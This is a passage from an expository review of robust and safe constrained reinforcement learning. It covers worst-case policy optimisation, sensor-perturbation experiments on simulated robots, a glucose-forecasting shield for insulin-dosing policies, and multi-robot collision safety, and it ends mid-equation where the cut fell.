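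Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 paper contains a similar trap with two environments, where gradient descent stays near a policy whose worst-case cost is 0.505, although another policy's is 0.1. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can solve the general problem unless P = NP. Even with an (s,a)-rectangular set, it is NP-hard to decide whether a robust CMDP with many constraints has a feasible policy. With a single constraint this is much easier, because the designer can use dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost and compare that cost with the budget.

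*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) introduced RNPG, a faster successor to EpiRC-PGS that removes the search over targets. RNPG compares a scaled-down objective with the largest constraint violation and reduces whichever is greater. On four small test problems it took 49 to 177 seconds, compared with 191 to 620 for EpiRC-PGS. The later hardness proof does not affect these timings, but it appears to conflict with the paper's claim that RNPG always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates.

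### Fixing violations before raising reward

Ma and colleagues' method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), also works without Lagrange multipliers. It adapts CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost, by using worst-case values and recording the best policy so far. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance $\delta$, RRPO updates the policy to reduce the violation. If the policy meets the constraints but its reward is below the current target, RRPO raises the reward. If both are satisfactory, RRPO saves the policy and makes that policy's reward the new target.

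The guarantee assumes accurate worst-case estimates and a minimum probability of visiting every state. It also depends on $k$, the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two environments in the set. After $T$ updates, the loss of reward is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{T} + k$, and the tolerance for violations is of the same order. More training shrinks $1/\sqrt{T}$ but not $k$, so the guarantee is weakest for large uncertainty sets, where a designer needs it most. Ma and colleagues added the $k$ term after reviewers' comments revealed an error in their proof. They acknowledge that a method trained only on the nominal environment should have a similar bound, so the theorem does not show that RRPO is safer than ordinary CRPO.

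The evidence for an advantage of RRPO over CRPO comes from experiments. In a 4 × 6 grid world with a cost limit of 0.2, the robot did not slip during training but could slip during testing. CRPO learned the shortest path, which risks violating the constraint when the robot slips, while RRPO learned a longer path that avoids the hazards. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to climb out of a valley, the car incurred a cost whenever its speed exceeded 0.06. When gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO's cost was much lower than CRPO's. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a robust method without a constraint scored highest but exceeded the energy limit. Among the policies within the limit, RRPO outperformed a robust primal-dual method.

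### Training an adversary alongside the policy

An algorithm can train an adversary to search for the worst environment instead of recalculating it for each policy. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) describes an algorithm that updates the policy and the transition probabilities in turn. Mirror descent multiplies each action's probability by a factor, so that better actions become more likely. The adversary makes similar updates to the transition probabilities to worsen the Lagrangian, while staying inside the uncertainty set.

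They assume that the set is convex and rectangular, that the run can start in any state, and that every environment in the set has a policy that satisfies the constraints with some slack. The error in the robust Lagrangian falls in proportion to $1/T$ with exact values and to $T^{-1/3}$ with values estimated from samples, so in the second case halving the error takes about eight times as much data. In their experiments, the practical version scored significantly better than robust variants of PPO-Lagrangian and another mirror-descent method, on a measure that subtracts penalties for constraint violations from the reward.

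However, this adversary chooses the worst environment for the weighted sum of reward and cost, which need not be the worst for cost. In the inspection example, if an inspection is worth less than one working step, the adversary chooses the environment with the most inspections, which is the safest one. Bossens and Nitanda also infer strong duality from the existence of policies with slack. The inspection example has a duality gap even though it has such policies. Always requesting, for instance, guarantees 0.222 inspections when only 0.1 are required.

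A fixed set of transition probabilities may also be the wrong model of the danger. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may respond to hesitation by closing the gap. They model the other drivers as an opponent with a policy of its own, so that the next state is

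$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, o_t) + \text{noise},$$

where $o_t$ stands for what the opponent does at step $t$. Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, learns $f$ from experience and subtracts a large penalty for any shortfall in safety. Policies that meet the constraint pay no penalty, so extra safety earns no credit.

If $f$ is smooth and the learned model's error estimates are reliable, the average loss of reward and the average violation per episode both tend to zero, and safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. But the bound contains constants raised to the power of the episode length. A constant of 2 becomes a factor of about a million over 20 steps, so the theorem gives little indication of how quickly the violations stop. In the experiments, RHC-UCRL met the constraint almost all the time, while an earlier algorithm without constraints did not.

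### How much simulator data is enough

Most of these guarantees are stated in terms of the number of policy updates, under the assumption that accurate worst-case values are supplied separately. Ganguly and Ghosh instead count the samples an algorithm has to draw from the simulator. They also show that policies that depend only on the current state can be suboptimal in a robust CMDP, even when the set is rectangular, because the best final action can depend on how much cost the run has already incurred.

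Their algorithm, RCVI, therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. It estimates the transition probabilities from samples and works backwards from the last step, calculating the worst-case reward and cost of each action. In each state it chooses the action, or mixture of two actions, with the highest reward that keeps the worst-case expected total cost within the limit.

When policies have memory, it matters whether the adversary is fixed or adaptive. A fixed adversary picks one environment for the whole run, while an adaptive one can change the transition probabilities at every step in response to what has happened. Ganguly and Ghosh describe a policy that exactly meets its constraint against a fixed adversary but violates it against an adaptive one. RCVI plans against an adaptive adversary, so its guarantee covers both.

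For total-variation sets, RCVI needs on the order of $|S||A|H^5/\varepsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ is the number of steps. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is already 1.28 billion. The resulting policy violates the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. Its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that meets the limit in every possible run, which is a much stricter requirement than the constraint. For the courier, that best policy always takes the long route and earns 6. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the robust optimum's 6.67, although RCVI may find it.

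### Whether robust optima also lie on a limit

The robust courier uses its whole budget in the worst environment, but the proof for ordinary CMDPs does not show that this always happens in robust problems. The proof works by mixing two occupancy measures and finding a policy that produces the mixture. When there are several environments, a policy that produces the mixture in one may not produce it in another.

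The result still holds if the program can pick a policy at random at the start of a run and follow it throughout. When it picks between two policies, its worst-case cost is at most the weighted average of their worst-case costs, and its worst-case reward is at least the weighted average of their worst-case rewards. If a supposed optimum had a worst-case cost below the limit, giving a small probability to a policy with a higher worst-case reward would therefore raise the worst-case reward without exceeding the limit.

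The result also holds without such mixtures if the set is (s,a)-rectangular and the run can start in any state. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that, under these conditions, a policy has the highest possible worst-case reward if no small change to it raises that reward. If a robust optimum has slack, policies with slightly different action probabilities are still feasible, because their worst-case cost is only slightly different. They therefore can't have a higher worst-case reward than the optimum, so the optimum would have the highest worst-case reward even without the constraint. If every policy with that reward breaks the limit, a robust optimum can't have slack.

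This result also limits the usefulness of RNPG's strongest guarantee, which assumes that the optimal policy satisfies the constraint with slack. When the set is rectangular and episodes can start in any state, this assumption holds only if some policy that is optimal without the constraint also satisfies it.

For other sets, a robust optimum can leave some of the budget unused even when the constraint matters. In the junction example, suppose the courier incurs a cost of 1 each time it continues on the new road, and the budget is 0.5. Continuing at both junctions earns 3 but costs 2. To guarantee more than 2, the courier must continue with a probability above two thirds at each junction, which has a worst-case cost of more than 1.1. The best permitted policy without memory therefore always leaves at the first junction, earning 2 and using none of the budget. If the courier can toss a biased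 coin before setting off, it can continue at both junctions on a quarter of its trips and leave at the first on the rest, which earns 2.25 and uses the whole budget.

A robust optimum with no slack in the worst environment may still have some in the environment where it runs. The amount depends on how close that environment is to the edge of the set.

### Too cautious, or infeasible

The usual objection to robust planning is that it gives up reward to protect against events that may never happen. If $q$ stays at 0.20, the robust courier loses 0.33 in reward per delivery with no benefit under the firm's constraint. If the firm allows for any $q$ up to 1, the courier's reward falls to 6.2. If the long route's collision probability could also exceed 0.05, there might be no feasible policy.

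Total-variation sets are especially prone to this problem. Ganguly and Ghosh note that the adversary can move some probability to any state, including states that never occur in the simulator. Their reward guarantee then becomes vacuous whenever some state makes the safety requirement impossible to meet. They find KL and chi-squared sets less conservative, because those sets allow only transitions that are possible in the simulator. But this restriction assumes that the simulator includes every kind of failure.

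Another reply is to use sets that link uncertain quantities together, but this is computationally difficult. In the roadworks example, linking them restores a feasible policy and a reward of 7. For a finite list of environments, however, Kitamura and colleagues' 2026 paper proves that finding a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard even without a separate constraint.

A designer can also plan for the average environment instead of the worst, as domain randomisation does. If $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.30, its average is 0.25, so the courier can take the short route 20% of the time and earn 6.8. It is then over budget whenever $q$ is above 0.25, which is half the time.

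If a realistic set is infeasible, meaning that no policy stays within budget in every environment in it, any policy the firm deploys could break the limit in conditions the firm considers possible. The firm would have to narrow the set with better data, change the equipment or accept a higher budget. If the set is infeasible only because rectangularity adds impossible combinations, the infeasibility isn't evidence of real danger, so the designer needs to check which environment causes the violation.

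## Experiments with disturbed sensor readings

Planning for the worst case requires a set of possible errors. For sensors, the designer can easily define this set by limiting how far each reading can be from the true value. Liu and colleagues were the first to directly test how much errors within such a limit raise the cost of policies trained by safe reinforcement learning.

### Six robot tasks

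The tests used Bullet-Safety-Gym, a set of simulated robot environments. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving along a corridor towards a distant target. It incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside the corridor and 1 for each step above a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for moving clockwise around a large circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a safe strip narrower than the circle. A car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" each performed both tasks.

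For each of the six combinations, Liu and colleagues trained policies with PPO-Lagrangian, using five random seeds and a cost limit of 5. They then froze the policies and altered the readings that the policies received, while the robots' true states stayed the same. Each number in a reading could be wrong by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant. They ran 50 episodes with each policy under each of these kinds of error:

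- **Random** errors are drawn uniformly from the allowed range at every step.
- **Action-changing** errors alter the policy's action probabilities as much as possible.
- **Reward-lowering** errors aim for the lowest reward.
- **Cost-raising** errors aim for the highest cost.
- **Reward-raising** errors aim for the highest reward.

The table gives the average cost per episode. Liu and colleagues tested reward-lowering errors on four of the six tasks.

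| Task | Steps per episode | No errors | Random | Action-changing | Reward-lowering | Cost-raising | Reward-raising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 200 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 0.04 | 0 | 184.0 | 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 100 | 0 | 20.5 | 48.3 | 0 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 200 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 0.03 | 65.6 | 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 300 | 1.3 | 29.6 | 4.9 | – | 38.6 | 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 300 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | – | 24.1 | 20.0 |
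| Ant-Circle | 300 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 67.4 | 80.6 |

Cost-raising and reward-raising sensor errors raised the average cost to at least four times the limit in every task. In Car-Run, the cost rose from 0.16 to about 184, while the reward rose from 561 to 625.

Reward-lowering errors reduced reward by between 11% and 64%, and the cost stayed the same or fell. Action-changing errors reduced reward by 11% in Car-Run and left the cost near zero, which fits the suggestion by Liu and colleagues that a robot doing badly at its task may stay away from danger. But the same errors raised the cost of both drone policies to more than eight times the limit.

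### Why higher reward can mean more danger

The courier that takes the short route whenever the parcel number is divisible by four shows how the aim of an error affects its result. With accurate readings, this courier earns 7 per delivery and spends its whole budget of 0.05 collisions. Suppose its scanner can misread the number by at most 1:

- If the errors raise reward as much as possible, three quarters of the parcels appear to be divisible by four. The courier earns 9 and has 0.15 expected collisions per delivery, three times the budget.
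- If the errors lower reward as much as possible, no parcel appears to be divisible by four. The courier earns 6 and has no collisions.
- If the scanner adds −1, 0 or 1 at random, a quarter of the parcels still appear to be divisible by four, so reward and cost stay the same.

In the first case, the errors turn the optimal policy into a tempting policy, which must break the constraint. Liu and colleagues state this in general in Proposition 1, but they assume that some error within the allowed range raises the reward of an optimal policy. No such error exists for the courier that tosses a coin and ignores its readings.

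The assumption about reward held in only part of the experiment. Errors meant to raise reward did so in all three Run tasks and in Ant-Circle, but reward fell from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle. The cost still rose far above the limit in those two tasks, but the proposition can't explain why.

The proposition also applies only to optimal policies. If a policy earns less than the optimal reward and its cost is below the limit, errors can raise its reward without breaking the constraint. One set of Car-Run policies that Liu and colleagues trained to withstand errors earned a reward of 506 with accurate readings and 553 with errors designed to raise its cost, and its average cost stayed at zero.

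The figures in the table may understate the worst case. Reward-raising errors produced a higher cost than "cost-raising" ones in four tasks, by a wide margin in Ant-Run and Car-Circle, so the "cost-raising" errors were not the most harmful possible in those tasks. The method for choosing errors relies on a neural network's estimates of future cost, which can be wrong. It also chooses each error as if all later readings would be accurate, so it can miss errors that do harm only in combination.

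### Training on disturbed readings

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on disturbed readings. The robot acts on readings with errors that raise either cost or reward, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy using the resulting reward and cost. The program then recalculates the errors for the new policy. The errors start small and grow during training, because large errors at the start could prevent the robot from exploring.

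In Car-Run, training on cost-raising errors reduced the average cost under those errors from 184 to 0.00. It also reduced the average cost under reward-raising errors to 0.02. When readings were accurate, the policies trained this way received 10% less reward than the standard ones in Car-Run, 40% less in Car-Circle and 56% less in Drone-Circle.

In theory, a policy that stays within the cost limit under the true cost-maximising errors is safe under all errors of the same size. The trained policies did not have this guarantee. Policies trained on cost-raising errors stayed within the limit under cost-raising errors in all six tasks, but exceeded it under reward-raising errors in five, with average costs of 5.3 to 13.5. Policies trained on reward-raising errors did better. They exceeded the limit in one task under reward-raising errors and in two under cost-raising errors, each time by less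 than 2.

Two other methods gave weaker protection. Training on random errors left Car-Run's cost under cost-raising errors almost unchanged, at 184. The second method adds a penalty to training whenever an error would change the policy's action probabilities. When the penalty used action-changing errors, the cost under cost-raising errors fell to 14 in Car-Run but rose to 126 in Car-Circle.

When this penalty used reward-raising errors, the robot often failed to learn its task. In Drone-Run, the reward fell from 346 to 0.3. Liu and colleagues explain that these errors produce readings to which the policy would respond with high-reward actions. The penalty then trains the policy to respond to those readings with the lower-reward actions it takes in the true state, so it stops exploring the actions it needs to learn.

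Later tests were less favourable to training on disturbed readings. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested policies that Liu and colleagues had released in three tasks, with errors of up to 0.10, two to four times as large as those in training. Targeted errors of this size caused high costs in the policies trained on disturbed readings. Policies trained with the penalty generally did better, and the version based on cost-raising errors had almost no cost in two of the tasks. However, in Drone-Run it earned only about half as much reward as the standard policy.

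*TCRL* tests Liu and colleagues' method against sensor errors that build up from one step to the next and are designed to both lower reward and raise cost. The experiments used 10 seeds and replaced the drone and the ant with a rolling ball. In Ball-Run, policies trained on cost-raising errors had an average cost of 4.6 under errors of that kind, but 29.3 under the errors that build up. In the two car tasks, the average cost was almost the same under both kinds of error.

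*TCRL* proposes a method that limits an estimate of the worst cost any allowed error could cause and makes the sequence of rewards harder to predict. It reduced the Ball-Run cost under linked errors to 1.6. Under ordinary cost-raising errors, though, it had a higher cost than Liu and colleagues' method in all four tasks. Each method therefore did best against the kind of error it was designed for.

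The new method's low costs under linked errors may also be partly due to a weak attack. These errors are meant to lower reward, but they raised the reward of the method's policies in all four tasks, for example from 760 to 900 in Car-Run.

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fuz-RL*, estimate future reward and cost without searching for a single worst case. They use a Choquet integral, a kind of weighted average that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, *Fuz-RL* outperformed earlier safe and robust methods under several types of uncertainty, but they note that it scales poorly to states described by many numbers.

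### Whether the policies were at the cost limit

According to Liu and colleagues' lemma, an optimal policy would have used the whole budget, but most of the policies they tested left much of it unused. With accurate readings, the policies for Car-Run, Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Car-Circle left about 3.7 or more unused. Only the Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle policies came close to the limit, with about 0.5 unused.

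Slack did not predict which policies would fail. The Drone-Run policies had the most slack, at 5, but random errors raised their cost to 20.5. The Ant-Circle policies had a slack of only 0.5 but stayed within the limit under random errors. Because the tasks and robots differ, this comparison can't rule out an effect of slack, but it provides no evidence for one.

The Car-Run policies probably keep the car just below the speed limit under normal conditions, which would explain both the rise in reward and the high cost. Reward in this task comes mainly from distance covered, so an 11% rise suggests that the car drove about 11% faster. The cost of 184 over 200 steps means that it was breaking a rule almost all the time. Expected cost does not measure how close a policy is to a violation, because a car 1% below the limit and a car 50% below it both have a cost of zero. It also does not measure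 how serious a violation is, since a step slightly above the limit adds the same cost as one far above it.

Using the rest of the budget would have added very little reward. If the car had behaved in 2.6% of episodes as it did under reward-raising errors, its average cost would have been 5 and its reward would have risen by about 1.7, or 0.3%. Training can therefore end with a policy that gets nearly the best possible reward while using almost none of the budget.

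Liu and colleagues also tested SAC-Lagrangian, CVPO and FOCOPS, three other safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The table compares these algorithms' Car-Run policies with those from several versions of PPO-Lagrangian. For SAC-Lagrangian, it shows the version with the highest reward.

| Car-Run policies | Reward without errors | Cost without errors | Cost with cost-raising errors |
|---|---|---|---|
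| PPO-Lagrangian | 561 | 0.16 | 184 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, trained on random errors | 557 | 0 | 184 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, penalty based on cost-raising errors | 552 | 0 | 3.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 545 | 0.32 | 168 |
| CVPO | 530 | 0.02 | 23 |
| FOCOPS | 509 | 0 | 27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, trained on cost-raising errors | 506 | 0 | 0 |

All these policies had almost the same expected cost when readings were accurate, so a difference in slack can't explain why their costs under cost-raising errors ranged from 0 to 184. Speed probably explains part of it, since the CVPO and FOCOPS cars earned less reward than the standard car and so presumably drove more slowly. The policy's sensitivity to its readings also seems to matter, since the version with the penalty earned almost as much reward as the standard policy, but its cost rose to only 3.3. Some of the variation may come from the errors themselves, because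 the method computes them from cost estimates that may be more accurate for some policies than for others.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues also found that a physical margin helps. Their FOCOPS cars drove more slowly than the standard car and had no cost under targeted errors of up to 0.10. But the margin does not protect against every kind of error, because Liu and colleagues' FOCOPS cars reached a cost of 27 with errors half as large.

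### Ordinary sensor error

The random errors in Liu and colleagues' experiments are closer to ordinary sensor noise than errors chosen to raise the cost are. They raised the cost less in every task, although the difference was fairly small in Car-Circle, where the average cost was 29.6 with random errors and 38.6 with cost-raising ones. Random errors still took the average cost over the limit in four of the six tasks, to between 14 and 30. The two ant policies stayed within the limit.

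In the *TCRL* experiments, random errors raised the cost of the standard Car-Run policies from 0 to 54.5 but made little difference in the other three tasks. Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that larger random errors, of up to 0.10, raised the cost sharply in all four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks they tested. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) reports that random noise in the readings during training reduced the reward of two safe reinforcement learning algorithms on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, but a lower reward doesn't imply a higher cost.

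In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on random errors brought the average cost under such errors within the limit in five of the six tasks, and in Drone-Circle it halved the cost to 7.3. The policies lost less than 4% of their reward in four tasks and gained slightly in Drone-Circle, but lost 25% in Ant-Circle. A designer who expects only random errors may therefore not need the more demanding training on worst-case errors.

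Real errors often fall between these two extremes. If a speed sensor always reads slightly low, a car that keeps its measured speed just below the limit will exceed the limit at every step. Independent random errors of the same size would sometimes make it drive too slowly. Liu and colleagues didn't test a constant error of this kind. They also didn't base the sizes of the errors on measurements of real sensors. They chose a larger range for the car because its tasks were simpler and easier to train.

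Fan, Jiang and colleagues compared the effects of random and targeted errors on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. Its policy was trained on the robot itself and was allowed to break a speed limit in at most 5% of steps. With accurate readings, it did so in 4.2% of steps, close to the maximum. With random errors, the robot broke the limit no more often than usual and never left the track. Targeted errors of the same size made it leave the track in most runs. They altered the compressed version of the camera image that the policy receives, so the test represents an attacker who has broken into the robot's software, not a dirty lens or a change in lighting.

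Total cost can be misleading when errors end an episode early. In Drone-Circle, Fan, Jiang and colleagues found that larger targeted errors ended most episodes early, which reduced the total cost per episode even though the cost per step kept rising. The same effect may explain why Liu and colleagues' drone had a lower total cost in this task under cost-raising errors than under action-changing errors.

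Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define safety in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how a system behaves over time. They also find that even optimal safe policies are vulnerable to disturbed readings, so the problem is not limited to safety defined as a constraint on expected total cost.

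## Simulation experiments with changed dynamics

A policy with accurate readings can still fail if its actions have different effects than they did in training. For example, the same dose of insulin lowers blood glucose by different amounts in different people with diabetes. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated patients to test whether a policy that is safe for one person is safe for others.

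### Training on one patient and testing on nine others

The simulator is a set of differential equations that track food through the gut, glucose through blood and tissue, and insulin from the injection site to the liver. It builds on the UVA/Padova family of models, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for simulated trials. Every five simulated minutes, the policy receives 14 numbers, including the glucose reading, its trend and the amount of insulin still active, and recommends a dose of insulin and an amount of carbohydrate. Its inputs do not include the patient's physiological parameters, such as sensitivity to insulin. The simulator also has its own safeguards. For instance, it blocks insulin when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL.

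The study covers three treatment settings: Type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, Type 2 with a pump, and Type 2 without one. Each setting has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. For each of the nine combinations of setting and age group, Kwon, Lamp and Feng trained policies on one patient in one-day episodes. They then tested these policies on the other nine patients in seven-day episodes, without further training.

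The experiments compared eight algorithms, with three random seeds each. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS and CRPO appeared in earlier sections. TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO also penalise cost with an adjustable weight. PCPO and CUP improve the policy and then project it back towards the constraint.

The study's comparison of known and unseen patients uses two clinical measures. Time-in-Range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The Risk Index is the average over time of

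$$r(G) = 10\,\Big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)\Big]^2,$$

where $G$ is the glucose level in mg/dL. It is zero at about 112 and reaches 7.7 at both ends of the target range. Outside the range it rises faster for low glucose, which is the more immediate danger. A level of 50 scores about the same as a level of 250, although 50 is only 20 below the range and 250 is 70 above it.

| Algorithm | Time-in-Range, known patients (%) | Time-in-Range, unseen patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk Index, known | Risk Index, unseen |
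|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.70 | 6.40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.34 | 19.97 |

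The paper gives a Time-in-Range above 80% and a Risk Index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Every algorithm except PCPO met both on known patients, but none of them met either on unseen patients. PPO-Lagrangian's Time-in-Range fell by 10.1 percentage points, which means about 2.4 more hours a day outside the target range.

The paper summarises the loss as more than 10%, but RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian lost less than 10 points. PCPO had almost no gap because it performed badly on the known patients too.

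The failures were mostly low-glucose events, which are more dangerous than high-glucose ones. Among unseen Type 1 patients, PPO-Lagrangian's rates were 13.3% for low-glucose events and 2.0% for high-glucose events. This suggests that its policies often gave these patients too much insulin for the food they ate.

### What the gap between patients measures

A policy trained on single days might perform worse over a week even with the same patient. According to an appendix, the results for known patients also come from seven-day episodes, so the longer test can't explain the gap between the two groups.

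The gap may arise because the policy is wrong for the new patients, or because they are harder to treat with any policy. To separate these explanations, one could train a policy on each new patient and test it on that same patient. The study also trains on only one patient at a time, to reflect how scarce individual medical data are, so it can't show how much of the gap would remain after training on a varied group.

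The clinical measures also differ from the cost that the algorithms constrained. When glucose is steady between 180 and 250 mg/dL, the training cost of each five-minute step is

$$0.35 \times \frac{G - 180}{50}.$$

A patient who stayed at 220 all day would therefore incur a cost of 0.28 per step, or about 81 over the day's 288 steps, which is below the limit of 100. A policy could satisfy the training constraint with a Time-in-Range of zero, so a policy that misses the 80% level hasn't necessarily exceeded the cost limit.

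Kwon, Lamp and Feng checked that policies with a lower cost tended to have a lower Risk Index. The cost therefore probably rose on unseen patients, but the paper doesn't tabulate it or report how much slack each policy had in training.

The table offers only indirect evidence about slack. CUP and FOCOPS had the lowest Risk Index on known patients and the largest increase on unseen ones. If a low Risk Index meant a low cost, these policies had the most slack and still deteriorated the most. They may have fitted the training patient more closely. Chance may also have contributed, because a lucky score on the known patient widens the gap. Either way, the result does not support the idea that a lack of slack caused the deterioration.

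### A shield that forecasts glucose

Kwon, Lamp and Feng then added a shield, a component that checks a policy's actions at run time and blocks or discourages those it predicts to be unsafe. The shield uses a neural network that forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead. The network has learned a set of typical glucose responses and combines them using weights fitted to the patient's recent data. Neither the network nor the policy needs retraining for a new patient.

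At each step, the shield does one of the following:

- **Below 60 mg/dL**, it calls for rescue carbohydrate, such as 15 g, and acts against any insulin dose.
- **From 60 to 80**, it makes no forecasts and leaves the decision largely to the policy. In this zone, small errors in the forecast led to repeated and unnecessary corrections.
- **At 80 or above**, it takes the insulin doses that the policy favours most, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for each pair. It penalises a pair if the forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold stricter than 180.

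A separate rule discourages large insulin doses while glucose is between 70 and 180. The penalties change the policy's action probabilities according to

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)},$$

where $M$ is −5, −10 or −15 for a penalised action and 0 for an action that the shield leaves alone. A penalty of −5 makes an action about 148 times less likely relative to the others, but not impossible.

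The lower threshold of 80 mg/dL is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the forecast period. If the forecast for an action stays at 80 or above, true glucose then stays at 70 or above unless the forecast overestimates it by more than 10. The paper concludes that any action the shield permits avoids low glucose with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

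This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the shield selects actions with favourable forecasts, and those forecasts are more likely to be too high. If $\alpha$ is 5% and the shield permits half of the actions it checks, up to 10% of the permitted actions could be unsafe. The guarantee also covers only the actions that the shield checks.

The assumption about forecast errors is doubtful for many patients. The network's average error in the main test was 2.8 mg/dL, well within the margin. But when the results are split by patient group, the average error was 30 for children with Type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. It exceeds 10 in five of the nine groups. The guarantee could still hold for those groups if most of the errors were underestimates, but the paper gives no evidence of this.

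### What the shield improved

The shield usually helped despite these weaknesses. The table shows, in percentage points, how it changed results for unseen patients. Variability, the study's third clinical measure, is the standard deviation of glucose divided by its mean.

| Algorithm | Time-in-Range, Type 1 | Time-in-Range, Type 2 with pump | Time-in-Range, Type 2 without pump | Variability, Type 2 without pump |
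|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The largest gains were for Type 2 patients with a pump, where CPO reached a Time-in-Range of 95%. For Type 1 patients, the paper gives an average gain of 6.1 points, which is close to the average for the six algorithms that improved, but the average across all eight is 4.5. For patients without a pump, CRPO's Time-in-Range with the shield has a standard deviation of exactly zero, so its gain of 11.8 points may be based on a single training run.

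The shield did little to improve PCPO. It selects from the actions that the policy is already likely to take, so it can't help much when those actions are rarely good.

For patients without a pump, three algorithms increased Time-in-Range but also glucose variability. Kwon, Lamp and Feng attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly. The results for TRPO-Lagrangian fit this explanation, since low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0% and high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%.

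Forecasting also worked better than fixed rules. A simpler, rule-based shield, modelled on the automatic cut-offs in insulin pumps, reacted only to current readings such as glucose, its trend and active insulin. When applied to PPO-Lagrangian in Type 1 patients, it reduced low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5% but increased high-glucose events from 2.0% to 14.2%, and Time-in-Range fell by more than 5 points. The forecasting shield reduced low-glucose events almost as much, to 4.0%, while high-glucose events rose only to 2.4%.

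Averaged over the three settings, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO reached about 87% on unseen patients with the shield, roughly what they achieved on known patients without it. FOCOPS and CUP stayed 8 to 10 points below their results on known patients. The shield might also have improved results on known patients, so these figures don't show that it specifically offsets the effect of changing patients.

### More robots in the same space

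The number of other agents that a policy has to deal with can also increase. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, trained groups of three simulated robots to reach goals without colliding, on maps with three obstacles in two-dimensional tasks and six in three-dimensional ones. They then tested the policies with up to 21 robots or obstacles on maps of the same size.

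The experiments measured the share of robots that stayed safe for a whole run. As the number of robots grew, this share fell for all the methods that relied on a learned policy for safety, and these methods often failed. They included MAPPO-Lagrangian (a multi-robot version of PPO-Lagrangian) and InforMARL with several penalties for violations.

Part of this fall would occur even if the robots handled each encounter as well as before. Suppose every other robot poses an independent 1% risk of collision during a run. A robot's total risk is then about 2% with two neighbours and about 18% with 20. A policy that barely meets a limit on collisions per robot in a group of three would therefore exceed it in a larger group. The results don't show how much of the fall came from this effect rather than from worse driving in crowded spaces.

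The method that Guo and colleagues propose stayed close to 100% safe. A learned policy gives each robot a nearby target every eight steps, and a fixed controller adjusts the robot's movement towards it. The controller's rule is that the distance between two robots $i$ and $j$ must satisfy

$$\|p_i - p_j\| \;\ge\; r_{ij} + d_0 + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

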